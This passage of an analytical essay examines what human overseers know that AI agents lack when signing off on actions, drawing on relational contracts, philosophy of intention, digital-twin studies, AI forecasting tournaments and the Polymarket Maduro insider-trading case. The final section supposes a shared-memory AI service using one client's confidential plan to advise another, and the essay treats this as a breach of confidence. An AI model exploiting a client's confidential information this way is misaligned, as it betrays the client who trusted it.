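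Taking the decision away from people may also lead them to stop collecting the information. Stein imagines a loan officer in Little Rock who studies local businesses carefully, but head office sends the money to Tulsa. He has less reason to do the research next time. A purchasing manager might likewise stop cultivating suppliers if the AI ignored what she told it. If the AI believed only documented promises, she would have a strong reason to document them, but Stein's model suggests that she might then spend too much time writing reports and too little learning about suppliers.

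### Forgotten, misunderstood and invented promises

When the request to switch foundries arrives, the manager has to remember last winter's phone call. None of these studies measured how often managers forget such promises. The foundry's owner has more reason to remember, since he is waiting for the order. The agent could ask him before switching, although he has a reason to exaggerate what she promised.

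Even a purchasing manager with a good memory may be wrong about what she and the foundry's owner agreed. Macaulay distinguishes unspoken understandings that both sides share from unspoken assumptions that conflict. In his example, the seller of some taxis assumes that it only has to repair or replace a faulty cab, while the buyer assumes that the seller must also pay for lost earnings. Neither has reason to notice the disagreement until a cab breaks down. Likewise, the purchasing manager may think she promised the foundry next year's order only if its price is competitive, while the owner thinks she promised it at any price.

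In *Building an Equilibrium*, Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021) studied such misunderstandings in a laboratory. Pairs of buyers and sellers played a trading game that they knew would change at some point, but not how. At the start, they could write down a non-binding agreement. Before the game changed, the researchers described several possible changes and asked participants what their agreement required in each case and what they expected to happen. Pairs who disagreed about what their agreement required were unlikely to do what each expected of the other. Pairs who did not meet each other's expectations tended to earn less after the change.

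These participants had a written statement to refer to, and only a short time had passed, so a manager relying on her memory of a phone call last winter may well do worse. But real business partners often have years to learn what the other means. Gibbons and Henderson (2011) argue in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* that people might believe a promise immediately but need time to reach a clear shared understanding of it.

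A manager might also invent a promise. Macaulay reports that salesmen took purchasing agents to dinner and gave them Christmas presents. If the manager likes the foundry's owner or doesn't want the trouble of changing suppliers, she can say she gave him her word, and nobody else in the company can easily contradict her.

Even so, the agent can put a limit on how much dishonesty it should tolerate. Suppose again that the chance of a shortage is 10% and that 40% of these cases involve a real understanding. The manager always mentions a real one, and she invents one in a share f of the other cases. When she claims to have made a promise, the probability that she is telling the truth is

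0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6f).

Staying with the foundry is worthwhile only if this probability is at least 75%, because the company gives up €150,000 to protect something worth €200,000 if it exists. Her claim therefore justifies staying as long as she invents a promise in no more than about 22% of cases where none exists. If she does so more often, the agent should recommend switching even when she objects, unless it can check her story.

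Requiring hard information doesn't eliminate this problem. Liberti and Petersen cite a study of a bank whose loan officers kept entering new values into its internal credit scoring system until the system approved the loan.

### Promises that someone else made

The person who approves a decision may not be the person who made the promise. A maker of car parts told Macaulay that its engineers had several times committed the company to buying expensive machines without adequate specifications. Salespeople tended to see contracts as an obstacle, while financial staff preferred precise terms that limited the company's risks. A finance director who is asked to approve the change of foundry because of the sum involved may never have heard of the promise.

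People also take relationships with them when they leave. Liberti and Petersen cite evidence that after a chief executive died or retired, firms were significantly more likely to switch to lenders the new chief executive had a relationship with. If the purchasing manager leaves the pump company, her successor will probably know as little about the telephone call as the AI does, even though the foundry's owner still expects the order.

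In a large organisation, an AI may be better placed than any one overseer to find such a promise. It could ask everyone who has dealt with the foundry in the past two years, while an overseer who relies on memory can only check her own. But it would have to ask about the foundry specifically, because an engineer who is asked "Do you know of any reason not to proceed?" might not think of a favour from last winter.

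A written contract can solve this problem within a company as well as between companies. Macaulay found that a production manager could learn from a detailed contract what the sales manager had agreed with a customer. A short internal note about the promise to the foundry would do the same, and the two companies would not have to negotiate a contract.

### Traces in orders and payments

An unwritten promise may still affect what a firm buys, sells and pays, and an AI can read those records. Macchiavello and Morjaria used such records to estimate what the Kenyan exporters' relationships were worth. Customs had recorded the buyer, seller, date, quantity and price of every rose export. Exporters could always sell at the Dutch flower auctions instead of to a direct buyer. If an exporter kept supplying a direct buyer when the auctions were paying more, the relationship had to be worth at least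 the revenue the exporter gave up.

An AI could make the same calculation from a company's invoices. If the pump company had repeatedly paid the foundry more than other foundries were asking, someone at the pump company may have thought the relationship was worth the difference. But the company might also have overpaid out of habit, and the invoices would not show what anyone had promised or when the promise ended.

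Records are also a poor guide to which relationships a business will protect in a crisis. After Kenya's disputed election in December 2007, ethnic violence kept about half the workers away from flower farms in the affected regions, so exporters had to choose which buyers to supply. Macchiavello and Morjaria found that deliveries held up best in relationships of intermediate age rather than the oldest. They argue that new relationships were not yet worth much, while exporters had already proved their reliability in the oldest ones and had less to gain by proving it again.

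Last winter's records show the foundry's emergency delivery, but they don't show the order the manager promised in return, because she has not placed it yet. If she keeps her promise, next year's invoices will contain some evidence of it. The agent needs the information now, while it is deciding whether to recommend the switch.

Much of this is unwritten only out of habit. The manager would probably not mind sending a follow-up email, and a recording of the call would have captured the promise. People leave other understandings unwritten on purpose. If the manager tells the foundry's owner "We'll look after you next year", putting that in writing would mean settling the quantity and price, and both might prefer to wait until they know how business is going. She could record the promise for the AI alone, but the note might turn up in a later lawsuit as evidence of a firmer commitment than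 she intended.

Some favours go unrecorded because they would embarrass the people involved. Macaulay mentions that a buyer's engineers might repay a helpful seller by writing specifications that only that seller could meet. An overseer who knows of such an arrangement knows something the AI doesn't, but she may use it to protect the engineers' friends at the company's expense.

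## Digital twins and a person's knowledge of their own intentions

An AI could ask the foundry's owner about the purchasing manager's promise, because he also knows about it. But the operations manager hasn't told anyone or written down that she plans to bring back a discontinued product and needs the old customer database to do it.

Two claims might explain why a person knows her own plans better than an AI does. The first is that she has direct access to her intentions, so she can tell what she intends without gathering evidence, while everyone else has to infer it from what she says and does. The second is that she has authority over her intentions, because she settles them by deciding and doesn't have to find them out. People often confuse these claims because both seem to make her the expert on her own future. Better prediction could weaken the first claim because it is about information,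 whereas the second is about who makes the decision.

### A shopper and a detective

A person's authority about their own intentions depends on a distinction that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe drew in *Intention* (1957). She separates estimates of the future from expressions of intention by asking what justifies them. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* explains that evidence that something will happen justifies a prediction, while reasons for finding it attractive justify an intention. "I am going to fail this exam" could be either. The student is predicting if they answer "Why?" with "I haven't opened the book", and announcing a plan if they answer "Because then my parents will let me study music."

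Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the list says butter and the man comes home with margarine, he made his mistake in the shop and can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter" for the same purchase, the mistake is in the detective's record. An intention is like the shopper's list, and a forecast is like the detective's record. If the manager says she will write to her old customers in March and then doesn't, she may still have been right about what she intended, but changed her mind or never got round to it.

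Anscombe gives less support to the idea that people know their intentions through inner access to them. She thinks it useless to explain intention by looking inward, and she notes that a description of what someone is doing is often a true description of what they intend. A colleague who sees the manager addressing letters to former customers knows roughly what she intends. Before she starts, her intention is hard for others to discover mainly because she has not yet acted on it.

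The manager's authority also comes with a disadvantage, because while she deliberates, an AI may be better placed than she is to say how she will decide. Hampshire and Hart (1958) argue in *Decision, Intention and Certainty* that someone who is still making up her mind cannot also be certain, on the evidence, of what she will decide. If she is already certain, she has either made the decision or stopped treating it as hers to make. An observer can be as certain as the evidence allows.

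### Porridge or prunes

If an AI could forecast a person's decision perfectly, she would still have something to decide, according to an argument that Donald MacKay, a Scottish neuroscientist, made in a 1960 article in the journal *Mind*. His *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* makes the same case with a choice of porridge or prunes for breakfast. MacKay supposes, for the sake of argument, that physical causes fix everything that happens in the brain, and imagines an observer who can inspect every detail of it.

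1. The observer calculates from the state of your brain that you will choose porridge.
2. He tells you so.
3. Hearing this changes your brain, which is now no longer in the state he based his calculation on.
4. If he tries to allow for the effect of telling you, he must also allow for the effect of that allowance, and so on without end.

Once he has told you what he predicts you will do, the prediction is "merely an invitation to choose how to act". You can do what he predicted or have the prunes instead. A sneeze is different, because past a certain point you will sneeze whatever anyone tells you.

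MacKay accepted that the observer could forecast your choice accurately "so long as" he said nothing to you about it. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, recounts MacKay's exchange with the philosopher John Watkins, who disliked the idea that a prediction could be true for the observer but not for the person choosing. MacKay conceded in reply that a chooser who thought he could falsify the observers' secret expectations would be deluding himself.

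Other critics attacked the fourth step, since an observer might find a prediction that comes true even when he announces it. MacKay considered a prediction that will come true exactly if you believe it. He said you would be correct to believe it but not incorrect to disbelieve it, because your disbelief would make it false. The philosopher William Hasker replied that on those terms no prediction could bind anyone, so the thesis was true by definition and uninformative. Coghill adds that a person may be unable to disbelieve a prediction even if disbelief is logically permissible. If an observer told him that he was about to order a full English breakfast without beans, he would believe it and order that, since he never has beans with it.

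Coghill also accuses MacKay of confusing two statements about necessity. Determinism supports □(B → A), where □ means "necessarily": in every possible case where the brain is in state B, the person does action A. It does not support B → □A, which means that if the brain is in state B, the person does A in every possible case, even cases where the brain is in a different state. Coghill thinks stating the argument in terms of possible worlds can repair it.

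Most sign-offs are probably like Coghill's breakfast. If an AI tells the manager "You will refuse to delete this year's payroll", she will agree and then refuse. Announcing a forecast matters more when the choice is close, or when she would enjoy proving the forecast wrong. *Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, by the philosopher Michael Scriven, describes a man who hears "I know what you are going to do about marrying that girl" and may care more about defying the speaker than about the merits of the marriage. But a simple computer program with no knowledge of itself can also defeat any prediction it receives, by printing 1 when it reads 0 and 0 when it reads 1. MacKay's argument therefore gives people no advantage in forecasting over an observer who keeps the forecast secret.

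### Plans that come to nothing

Access to one's own intentions would be of little use if people rarely acted on them. In a 2016 review, the psychologists Paschal Sheeran and Thomas Webb concluded that people carry out their intentions about half the time. Part of their evidence was their earlier analysis of 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened people's intentions, for example to exercise. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behaviour changed by only 0.36.

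A person's intention can change what an AI should do even if she is only 50% likely to carry it out. With the payoffs in the database example, the AI should keep the data if the chance that somebody will need it is above about 4.8%. The AI doesn't know about the manager's plan, so it puts that chance at 2% and deletes the data. If it knew about the plan and assumed that she would carry it out half the time, it would put the chance at about 50%, and deleting the data would have an expected loss of €95,000. Even if she carried out only one plan in twenty, the AI should keep the data.

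People are also poor at forecasting how well they will behave. In a study published in 2000, the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students about an upcoming charity daffodil sale on campus. 83% of the students predicted that they would buy at least one flower, but they expected only 56% of their fellow students to do so. When the sale took place, 43% bought one. The students predicted other people's generosity better than their own, although they presumably knew far more about themselves.

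However, this result concerns the average. A student who estimates that 56% of the others will buy a flower has not predicted which of them will. In a 2006 follow-up, Epley and Dunning found that self-knowledge made people's predictions more biased but also more correlated with what each person did. People overestimated how well they would behave, but they still knew something about how they differed from others.

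An AI with a record of the manager's past plans could correct for her optimism. If she has announced ten product launches in five years and gone ahead with three, 30% is a better starting estimate than the one she would give. But even if the AI predicts better than she does whether she will follow through, it can do so only for plans it knows about.

### What 85% accuracy means

A digital twin is a language model given data about one person to predict that person's answers or choices. Twins are the most direct test of how much a machine can work out about an individual. The best-known early study is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and their views on society. The researchers gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer surveys as that person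 would. The participants answered the same surveys themselves, then did so again two weeks later.

The headline figure was 85% accuracy on 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. The twins actually matched 68.85% of the participants' answers. The participants matched 81.25% of their own answers when they repeated the survey, and Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

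scaled accuracy = (twin's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers) = 68.85 / 81.25 ≈ 0.85.

Random guessing would have matched 27% of answers, and a twin that knew only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology had a scaled accuracy of 71%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) therefore estimates that the interview added roughly 15 points over those four facts alone.

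Scaling is reasonable, since we shouldn't expect a twin to predict answers that a person gives more or less at random. But a scaled score of 100% doesn't mean perfect prediction, and scores can go higher. If a man answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, with no pattern, his answers on two occasions match 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A twin that always answers "yes" for him is right 70% of the time, so its scaled score is 70/58, or 121%. It predicts his answers better than his own earlier answers do, without any information about his state of mind on the day.

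The scaling also doesn't account for self-knowledge. Participants answered the survey twice, two weeks apart, but Park and colleagues did not ask them to forecast their later answers. Someone who changed her mind about a policy in between lowers the agreement figure, even though she may know what she now thinks and why.

A 2026 revision of the study, which uses Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, gives some idea of where the twins' accuracy comes from. In their interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. When the researchers randomly removed 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A model seems to need little material to learn a person's general outlook.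 But if the manager mentioned her plan for one product only once, removing 80% of the transcript would probably remove the plan too.

### Predicting an answer and recognizing a person

A model can predict someone's answers accurately without knowing anything that distinguishes her from other people. Suppose six managers rate from 1 to 7 how willing they are to delete old data. Three answer 5 and three answer 6. A twin that answers 5 for everyone is off by half a point on average, which is an accuracy of 92% on a scale six points wide, but its answers don't show which managers are more willing.

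Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to over 500 questions on their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the dataset's creators had reported an accuracy of about 72%, or 88% after scaling. Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job, and gave the twins the same questions. The correlation in the table measures how well the twins' answers tracked differences between people on the same question.

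| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond the 14 demographic facts, and the difference was not statistically significant. They improved the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still low. Squaring it suggests that the twins accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question.

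Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in 2024, but Peng and colleagues point out that these were calculated across questions, separately for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by knowing that nearly everyone agrees more with some statements than with others. Similarly, an AI that knows managers are more willing to delete temporary files than payroll records would predict any one manager's sign-offs quite well without knowing anything about her in particular.

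The same pattern appears in newer work with other models. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested several language models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500 and found accuracies of 67.8% to 72.0%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were no better than chance. *Synthetic Personalities* cites a 2026 benchmark, Psych-201, on which giving an ordinary chat model a description of a person did not improve its predictions of that individual. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) also argues that richer descriptions do not make models faithful to individuals.

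The revised study by Park and colleagues is the best evidence that twins can do better. A twin given only demographic facts matched the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time, but matched the person's own answers only 61% of the time, so it was closer to a generic respondent than to the individual. A twin given both the interview and the survey answers matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. Participants matched their own earlier answers 80% of the time.

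The two groups may disagree partly because they asked different questions. Park and colleagues predicted answers to a standard survey whose themes overlapped with the interviews, while Peng and colleagues included newly designed studies on subjects such as luxury goods and hiring algorithms. Park and colleagues also used a newer model. The correlation of 0.197 may not be a lasting limit, but people's answers to one set of questions seem to help much less in predicting their answers to questions of a different kind. An AI predicting a manager's sign-offs would probably learn more from her past sign-offs than from her personality tests.

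### Choices with money at stake

Unlike approving a deletion, answering a survey usually has no consequences. The closest these studies come to a real decision is a set of five economic games that Park and colleagues' participants played for money. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. The researchers scaled every choice from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction was from what the person did.

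| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.39 |
| The average choice, for everyone | 0.28 |
| Twins, depending on their data | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| The person's own choice, two weeks apart | 0.21 |

The twins did about as well as a forecaster who expected everyone to make the average choice. Giving them interview and survey data did not reduce the error, and it seemed to make them slightly worse at distinguishing people who would choose more from those who would choose less. The correlations were 0.45 to 0.50, compared with 0.56 for twins that had only demographic facts. A model that the researchers trained on participants' own responses reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

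Park and colleagues trace the failure to "hyper-rationality". The twins' choices came closer than real people's to earning the most money possible. They suggest that interviews may reveal how people see themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is involved. Epley and Dunning's students made the opposite mistake, expecting to be more generous than they were. Someone forecasting whether a person will act generously would therefore have reason to distrust both the person's own prediction and the twin's.

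Zhang and Ma also found twins to be more rational than people in other tasks. In a hypothetical vaccine decision, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, apparently because harm from acting feels worse than harm from doing nothing. Among the models for which Zhang and Ma give a figure, 0.2% to 9.4% of twins refused. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known effects of this kind, while the other models reproduced five to seven.

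Zhang and Ma also tested whether twins respond to events, using surveys from the COVID-19 pandemic. Accuracy hardly changed when they gave the models the date, a description of the state of the pandemic or news from the time. With DeepSeek V4-Flash, it stayed between 76.5% and 77.0%. The survey answers may not have depended much on the news, but plans often do. The manager may have decided last Tuesday to bring back her product, after a competitor closed, and a twin built from her long-standing opinions would have no information about that decision.

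None of these experiments tested a twin against an overseer on a sign-off. They also gave the twins survey answers and interviews rather than a person's calendar or drafts, which are more likely to reveal a plan. They show that a model can learn a good deal about someone's general attitudes, but that this knowledge has so far been a poor guide to what the person will do in a particular situation. The manager's access to her own unspoken plan is still a real advantage, at least until she writes the plan down where the AI can read it.

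### Before the overseer has made up her mind

Now suppose the manager is only wondering whether to bring the product back. She has no intention yet that she could tell the AI about, so both of them can only forecast what she will decide, and the AI may be better at it. If the AI asks her to guess, she may be too optimistic, as the daffodil buyers were when they predicted their own behavior. She may still know things that bear on the decision, such as what a former customer told her, and the AI should ask about those directly.

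At this stage, the AI can easily misread her approval. If it tells her only that no program has used the database for fourteen months, she may approve the deletion because she has no plan that would rule it out. That would not mean she has decided against the product. The AI would do better to ask whether she is considering anything that would need the data, and when she expects to decide.

Waiting can then be worthwhile, even if her answer today would be worthless. Suppose there is a 2% chance that she will bring the product back, that this is the only possible use for the data, and that she will decide within a month. Keeping the database until she decides, at a cost of €500, and then deleting it unless she needs it, has an expected payoff of €9,300, compared with €5,800 for deleting it now. The AI gains by waiting for a decision she has not yet made, but it would gain nothing if it could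 already predict that decision with certainty.

Acting on an uncertain forecast could also make it come true. If the AI expects her to drop the idea and deletes the customer records, bringing the product back becomes harder and she may well drop it. The AI will then log a correct prediction, although she might have gone ahead if it had kept the records. A fair test of such forecasts requires cases in which the AI predicted her decision and left her options open until she made it.

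Telling her "You will probably drop this product" could discourage her or provoke her into going ahead, without teaching her anything about the product. The AI's estimate of sales would be more useful to her, because it would help her judge whether the relaunch is a good idea.

Her authority here is the power to decide, and it does not depend on her being hard to predict. If a silent observer always knew in advance what she would choose, the observer would learn nothing from her answer, but she would still decide whether the product came back. Whether an AI should respect that authority is a separate question from whether she knows something the AI doesn't. But as long as the AI's forecasts are imperfect, each decision she makes is also a fact the AI lacks until she tells someone or begins to act.

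## Forecasting systems and people who know what others plan

The operations manager knows that the finance director hopes to sell the division because he told her. A skilled forecaster who had never met him might have judged from the accounts that a sale was fairly likely, but the manager only had to be there when he mentioned it. Unlike her own intention to bring back a product, this plan is his, and he can change it without telling her.

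### AI forecasters in 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general language model inside a program that guides it through research and prompts it for a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a trial of one built by the company FutureSearch. The question was whether the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The system started three subagents and read 16 websites within two minutes, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%.

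In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake its community of users by April 2026. It expected them to overtake its Pro Forecasters, whom it chooses for their track records, by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, and other AIs came second and fifth. The questions included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the contest covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts made several years ahead.

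Metaculus ran a stricter comparison between January and April. A team of ten Pros and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus had picked the bots by their results on other questions, and they couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. If p is the probability a team gave to what then happened, the bots' score on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln( p(bots) / p(Pros) ).

A negative score means the Pros did better. The table shows the average score per question in this tournament and four earlier ones.

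| Tournament | Bots' score against Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January to April 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

If the Pros give 60% to something that happens, bots score about −20 for giving it 49% and −1.25 for giving it about 59%. The smaller gap could easily be chance. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still beat every bot.

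Results on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, have moved the same way. In an earlier round, superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, were still modestly ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably caught up with skilled humans. Its author works with Preseen, which sells AI forecasts.

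These systems can search widely. The bot that won Metaculus's spring tournament used a news service, several AI search tools and screenshots of the web pages that would settle each question, according to its builder. Metaculus also tested one model with eleven search setups and found that none clearly outperformed the others. The British startup Mantic also uses paywalled datasets, Hindustan Times reports.

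But all of this material is published or for sale, and the Pros could presumably find most of it too. The tournaments therefore test foresight among forecasters with roughly the same facts, as Meehl's comparisons of clinicians and formulas did. They give an ordinary manager good reason to defer to an AI about next month's oil price, but not about the finance director's plans.

### A soldier's bets on Maduro

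US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas in the early hours of 3 January 2026. On the betting site Polymarket, people had been trading "Yes" shares that paid $1 if he lost power by the end of the month and nothing if he didn't. A price of 7 cents therefore implied a chance of roughly 7%.

One account bought more than 436,000 "Yes" shares for $32,538, an average of about 7.4 cents each, and made more than $404,000, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), a lawsuit by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator. The prices in the table below also come from the complaint, and the times of the president's order and the first explosions come from We Are The Mighty, a military news site.

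| US Eastern time | Event | Price of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December to the morning of 2 January | The account buys about 178,600 shares | Below 13 cents |
| 2 January, 8:30 to 10 pm | It buys more than 250,000 more | Below 13 cents |
| Later that evening | President Trump gives the order to go | Below 13 cents, apart from a momentary spike to about 22 |
| 3 January, about 1 am | Explosions begin in Caracas | Below 13 cents until at least 1:15 |
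| 4:21 am | Trump announces the capture | 37.5 cents |
| 4:25 am | | 95.5 cents |

The trader was not publicly identified at first. Two days after the raid, the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2026) wrote that it was impossible to tell whether the trader had been lucky or had heard secret deliberations. In April, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*, he was involved in planning and carrying out the operation from about 8 December and had signed agreements to keep classified information secret. The department alleges that he opened the account on 26 December, placed about 13 bets, all on "Yes", and made $409,881 on four questions about Venezuela.

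The trades are not in much doubt, because Polymarket runs on a public blockchain that anyone can inspect. No jury has yet considered the allegations that Van Dyke made them and that he did so because of what he knew. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that on 26 October a federal court refused to dismiss the charges, clearing the way for a trial. The court ruled on what the law covers, not on whether he did it. The complaint states that he had secret information before his first trade, but does not specify which details.

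The evidence about other traders is much weaker. AMBCrypto's *‘Yes’ shares surged before the news* reports that a blockchain analytics firm flagged three accounts that made a total of $630,484 on Maduro's removal. Prosecutors attribute one of these accounts, which made most of that money, to Van Dyke. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions an Associated Press report on new accounts that bet successfully on a ceasefire between the US and Iran on 7 April. The timing of these other traders' bets is suspicious, but some people win long-shot bets by luck.

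### The price of knowing

Someone who believed the market's 7.4% could not expect to profit by buying at 7.4 cents. Someone who knew of the operation and put its chance of success at q could expect to make

q − 0.074 dollars per share.

A trader certain that the raid would happen in time and succeed would expect a profit of 92.6 cents per share. A trader who gave it only an even chance would still expect 42.6 cents per share, or about $185,000 on 436,000 shares. The bet was worth making at any probability above 7.4%.

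The $404,000 overstates what such knowledge is worth on average, because most of the time there is no raid to know about. Suppose a trader could always learn the answer in advance. In 7.4% of cases the answer would be yes, and a "Yes" share would earn 92.6 cents. In the other 92.6%, the trader would buy a "No" share for 92.6 cents and earn 7.4 cents. The value of information per share, ignoring the effect of the purchases on the price, is

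0.074 × 92.6 + 0.926 × 7.4 ≈ 13.7 cents.

An overseer's knowledge of other people's plans probably has a similar pattern. Usually she can report only that she has heard of no relevant plans, which helps a little, but occasionally she knows something that reverses the decision.

Metaculus's scoring formula allows a rough comparison between inside knowledge and better foresight. Someone whose inside knowledge made them 90% sure that Maduro would fall would have beaten the market by 100 × ln(0.90/0.074), or about 250 points, on that question. Averaged over 99 questions, that is 2.5 points per question, twice the gap that remained between the bots and the Pros. But the bots' average score rose by about 19 points per question between the second quarter of 2025 and early 2026. To match that gain, someone would need the same advantage on seven or eight of the 99 questions.

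Being told a secret helps enormously with a very small number of questions, unlike better foresight, which helps a little with almost all of them. The account traded only on Venezuela, and knowing about the raid would not have helped anyone predict the hantavirus outbreak. An overseer likewise knows the plans of only a handful of people close to her. If an AI brings her a thousand proposed actions, what she has heard may be relevant to only two or three, and she still has to notice which ones.

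The market's price of 7.4% was not necessarily a mistake, though a better forecaster may have been able to justify a higher figure from public evidence. Similarly, the actuarial table was not wrong about Professor Glotz just because it didn't include his broken leg.

### From a plan to its effects

Trump gave the order only after the last large bet. A person who had helped plan the raid would have known that the military was ready, but not that the president would decide to go ahead that night. Overseers, too, often know of a plan without knowing whether it will be carried out. The finance director hopes to sell the division, but he may not find a buyer, or the board may stop him.

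The overseer's information also goes out of date. If one plan in ten is dropped each month, a plan she heard about six months ago has a 53% chance of still being in force (0.9⁶). She can ask the finance director whether he still plans to sell, while an AI that has never heard of the plan has no reason to ask. If she doesn't check, she may keep blocking deletions for a sale he has already abandoned.

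Someone who knows about a plan can be wrong about what follows, even when the plan goes ahead. The same account also bought "Yes" shares in the question "Will the U.S. Invade Venezuela by January 31, 2026?" DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Sparks Outrage, Settling $10.5M Venezuela Invasion Market as ‘No’* reports that the question settled as "No" despite the raid, and that the decision caused an outcry among traders. The account had already sold its shares at a profit. If its owner had kept them until the question settled, they would have been worthless, no matter how much the owner knew about the troops' plans.

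In the database example, the chance that somebody will need the data is

P(needed) = P(sale) × P(needed | sale) + P(no sale) × P(needed | no sale).

The manager has private information about P(sale), but the AI may have a better idea of P(needed | sale), because it has read about many companies that changed hands. Suppose the chance of a sale is 40%, and the chance that somebody needs the data if there is no sale is 2%. If the manager believes that a buyer would need the old records half the time, she puts the overall chance that they will be needed at 21.2%, above the 4.8% at which keeping the database becomes worthwhile. But if buyers actually need such records only one time in twenty, the overall chance is 3.2%, and she would be wrong to stop the AI from deleting them, even though the plan to sell is real and the AI didn't know about it.

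If she is free to, she should preferably tell the AI about the possible sale and let it estimate the effect. However, AI forecasters may be weaker at conditional forecasts ("If this happens, how likely is that?") than their tournament results suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the article expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions.

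### Plans that leave traces

Some plans are public, but on pages that hardly anyone reads. According to Telling the Future, Preseen's agent monitored Vatican newsletters to answer a question about the Pope's travel. For another question, it read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board. An overseer who had heard about the Pope's trip from a friend in Rome might have known only what the agent could also find out.

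Secret plans also leave traces when people who know about them act on that knowledge. Fortune (2026) reports that the political researcher Tyson Brody found the Maduro account in Polymarket's trading data soon after the raid. The account was about a week old and had become the largest holder of "Yes" shares. In its October ruling, the court cited published reports that foreign adversaries routinely search prediction markets for clues to US operations.

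Suppose an AI had noticed the account on the evening of 2 January. How far it should have raised its forecast depends on how much more common such bets are before a real operation than at other times. If they are five times as common, Bayes' rule gives

odds of Maduro's fall = (0.074 / 0.926) × 5 ≈ 0.40,

which is a probability of about 29%. If they are twenty times as common, it is about 62%. To estimate that ratio, the AI would need to know how often new accounts place large bets on long shots and lose. A machine that can read the whole trading history is better placed to find out than a person is. Other traders evidently drew no such conclusion at the time, since the price stayed below 13 cents even after the account had bought most of its shares.

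Traces can also appear too late. The explosions in Caracas were an obvious trace, but the price was still only 37.5 cents when Trump made his announcement about three hours later. An AI about to delete a database may have to act before any trace appears. A plan that exists only in conversation leaves nothing for an AI to find until somebody books a meeting, moves money or, as in the Caracas case, places a bet.

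### One AI, several clients

An AI could also learn about people's plans because those people use it. The forecasting company Mantic supplies a large American company with scenarios for the regulation of its industry and has also worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

Suppose the pump company and two hundred of its suppliers all use the same AI service. The foundry asks the AI to help plan a furnace closure. A week later, the purchasing manager asks the AI whether to give the foundry next year's order. She may know the private plans of the three or four owners she talks to by phone, but the AI could know those of all two hundred suppliers.

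Whether the AI has information about the closure depends on how the service is built. If each client has its own copy of the model and no copy can read another client's files, the copy advising the purchasing manager has no more information about the furnace than she does. If the copies share a memory, the AI has the information, but the foundry provided it in confidence, so the AI may have no right to use it on the pump company's behalf.

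An AI could breach that confidence without stating the secret. Van Dyke's agreement, as the CFTC describes it, forbade revealing secrets "by writing, word, conduct, or otherwise". He argued that the fraud charge should fail because he had not directly disclosed anything to a third party. The court replied that this argument concerned how he had allegedly exploited the information, not whether the information belonged to the government. An AI that told the purchasing manager to leave the foundry because of the closure would also be exploiting the foundry's secret, even if it never mentioned the furnace.

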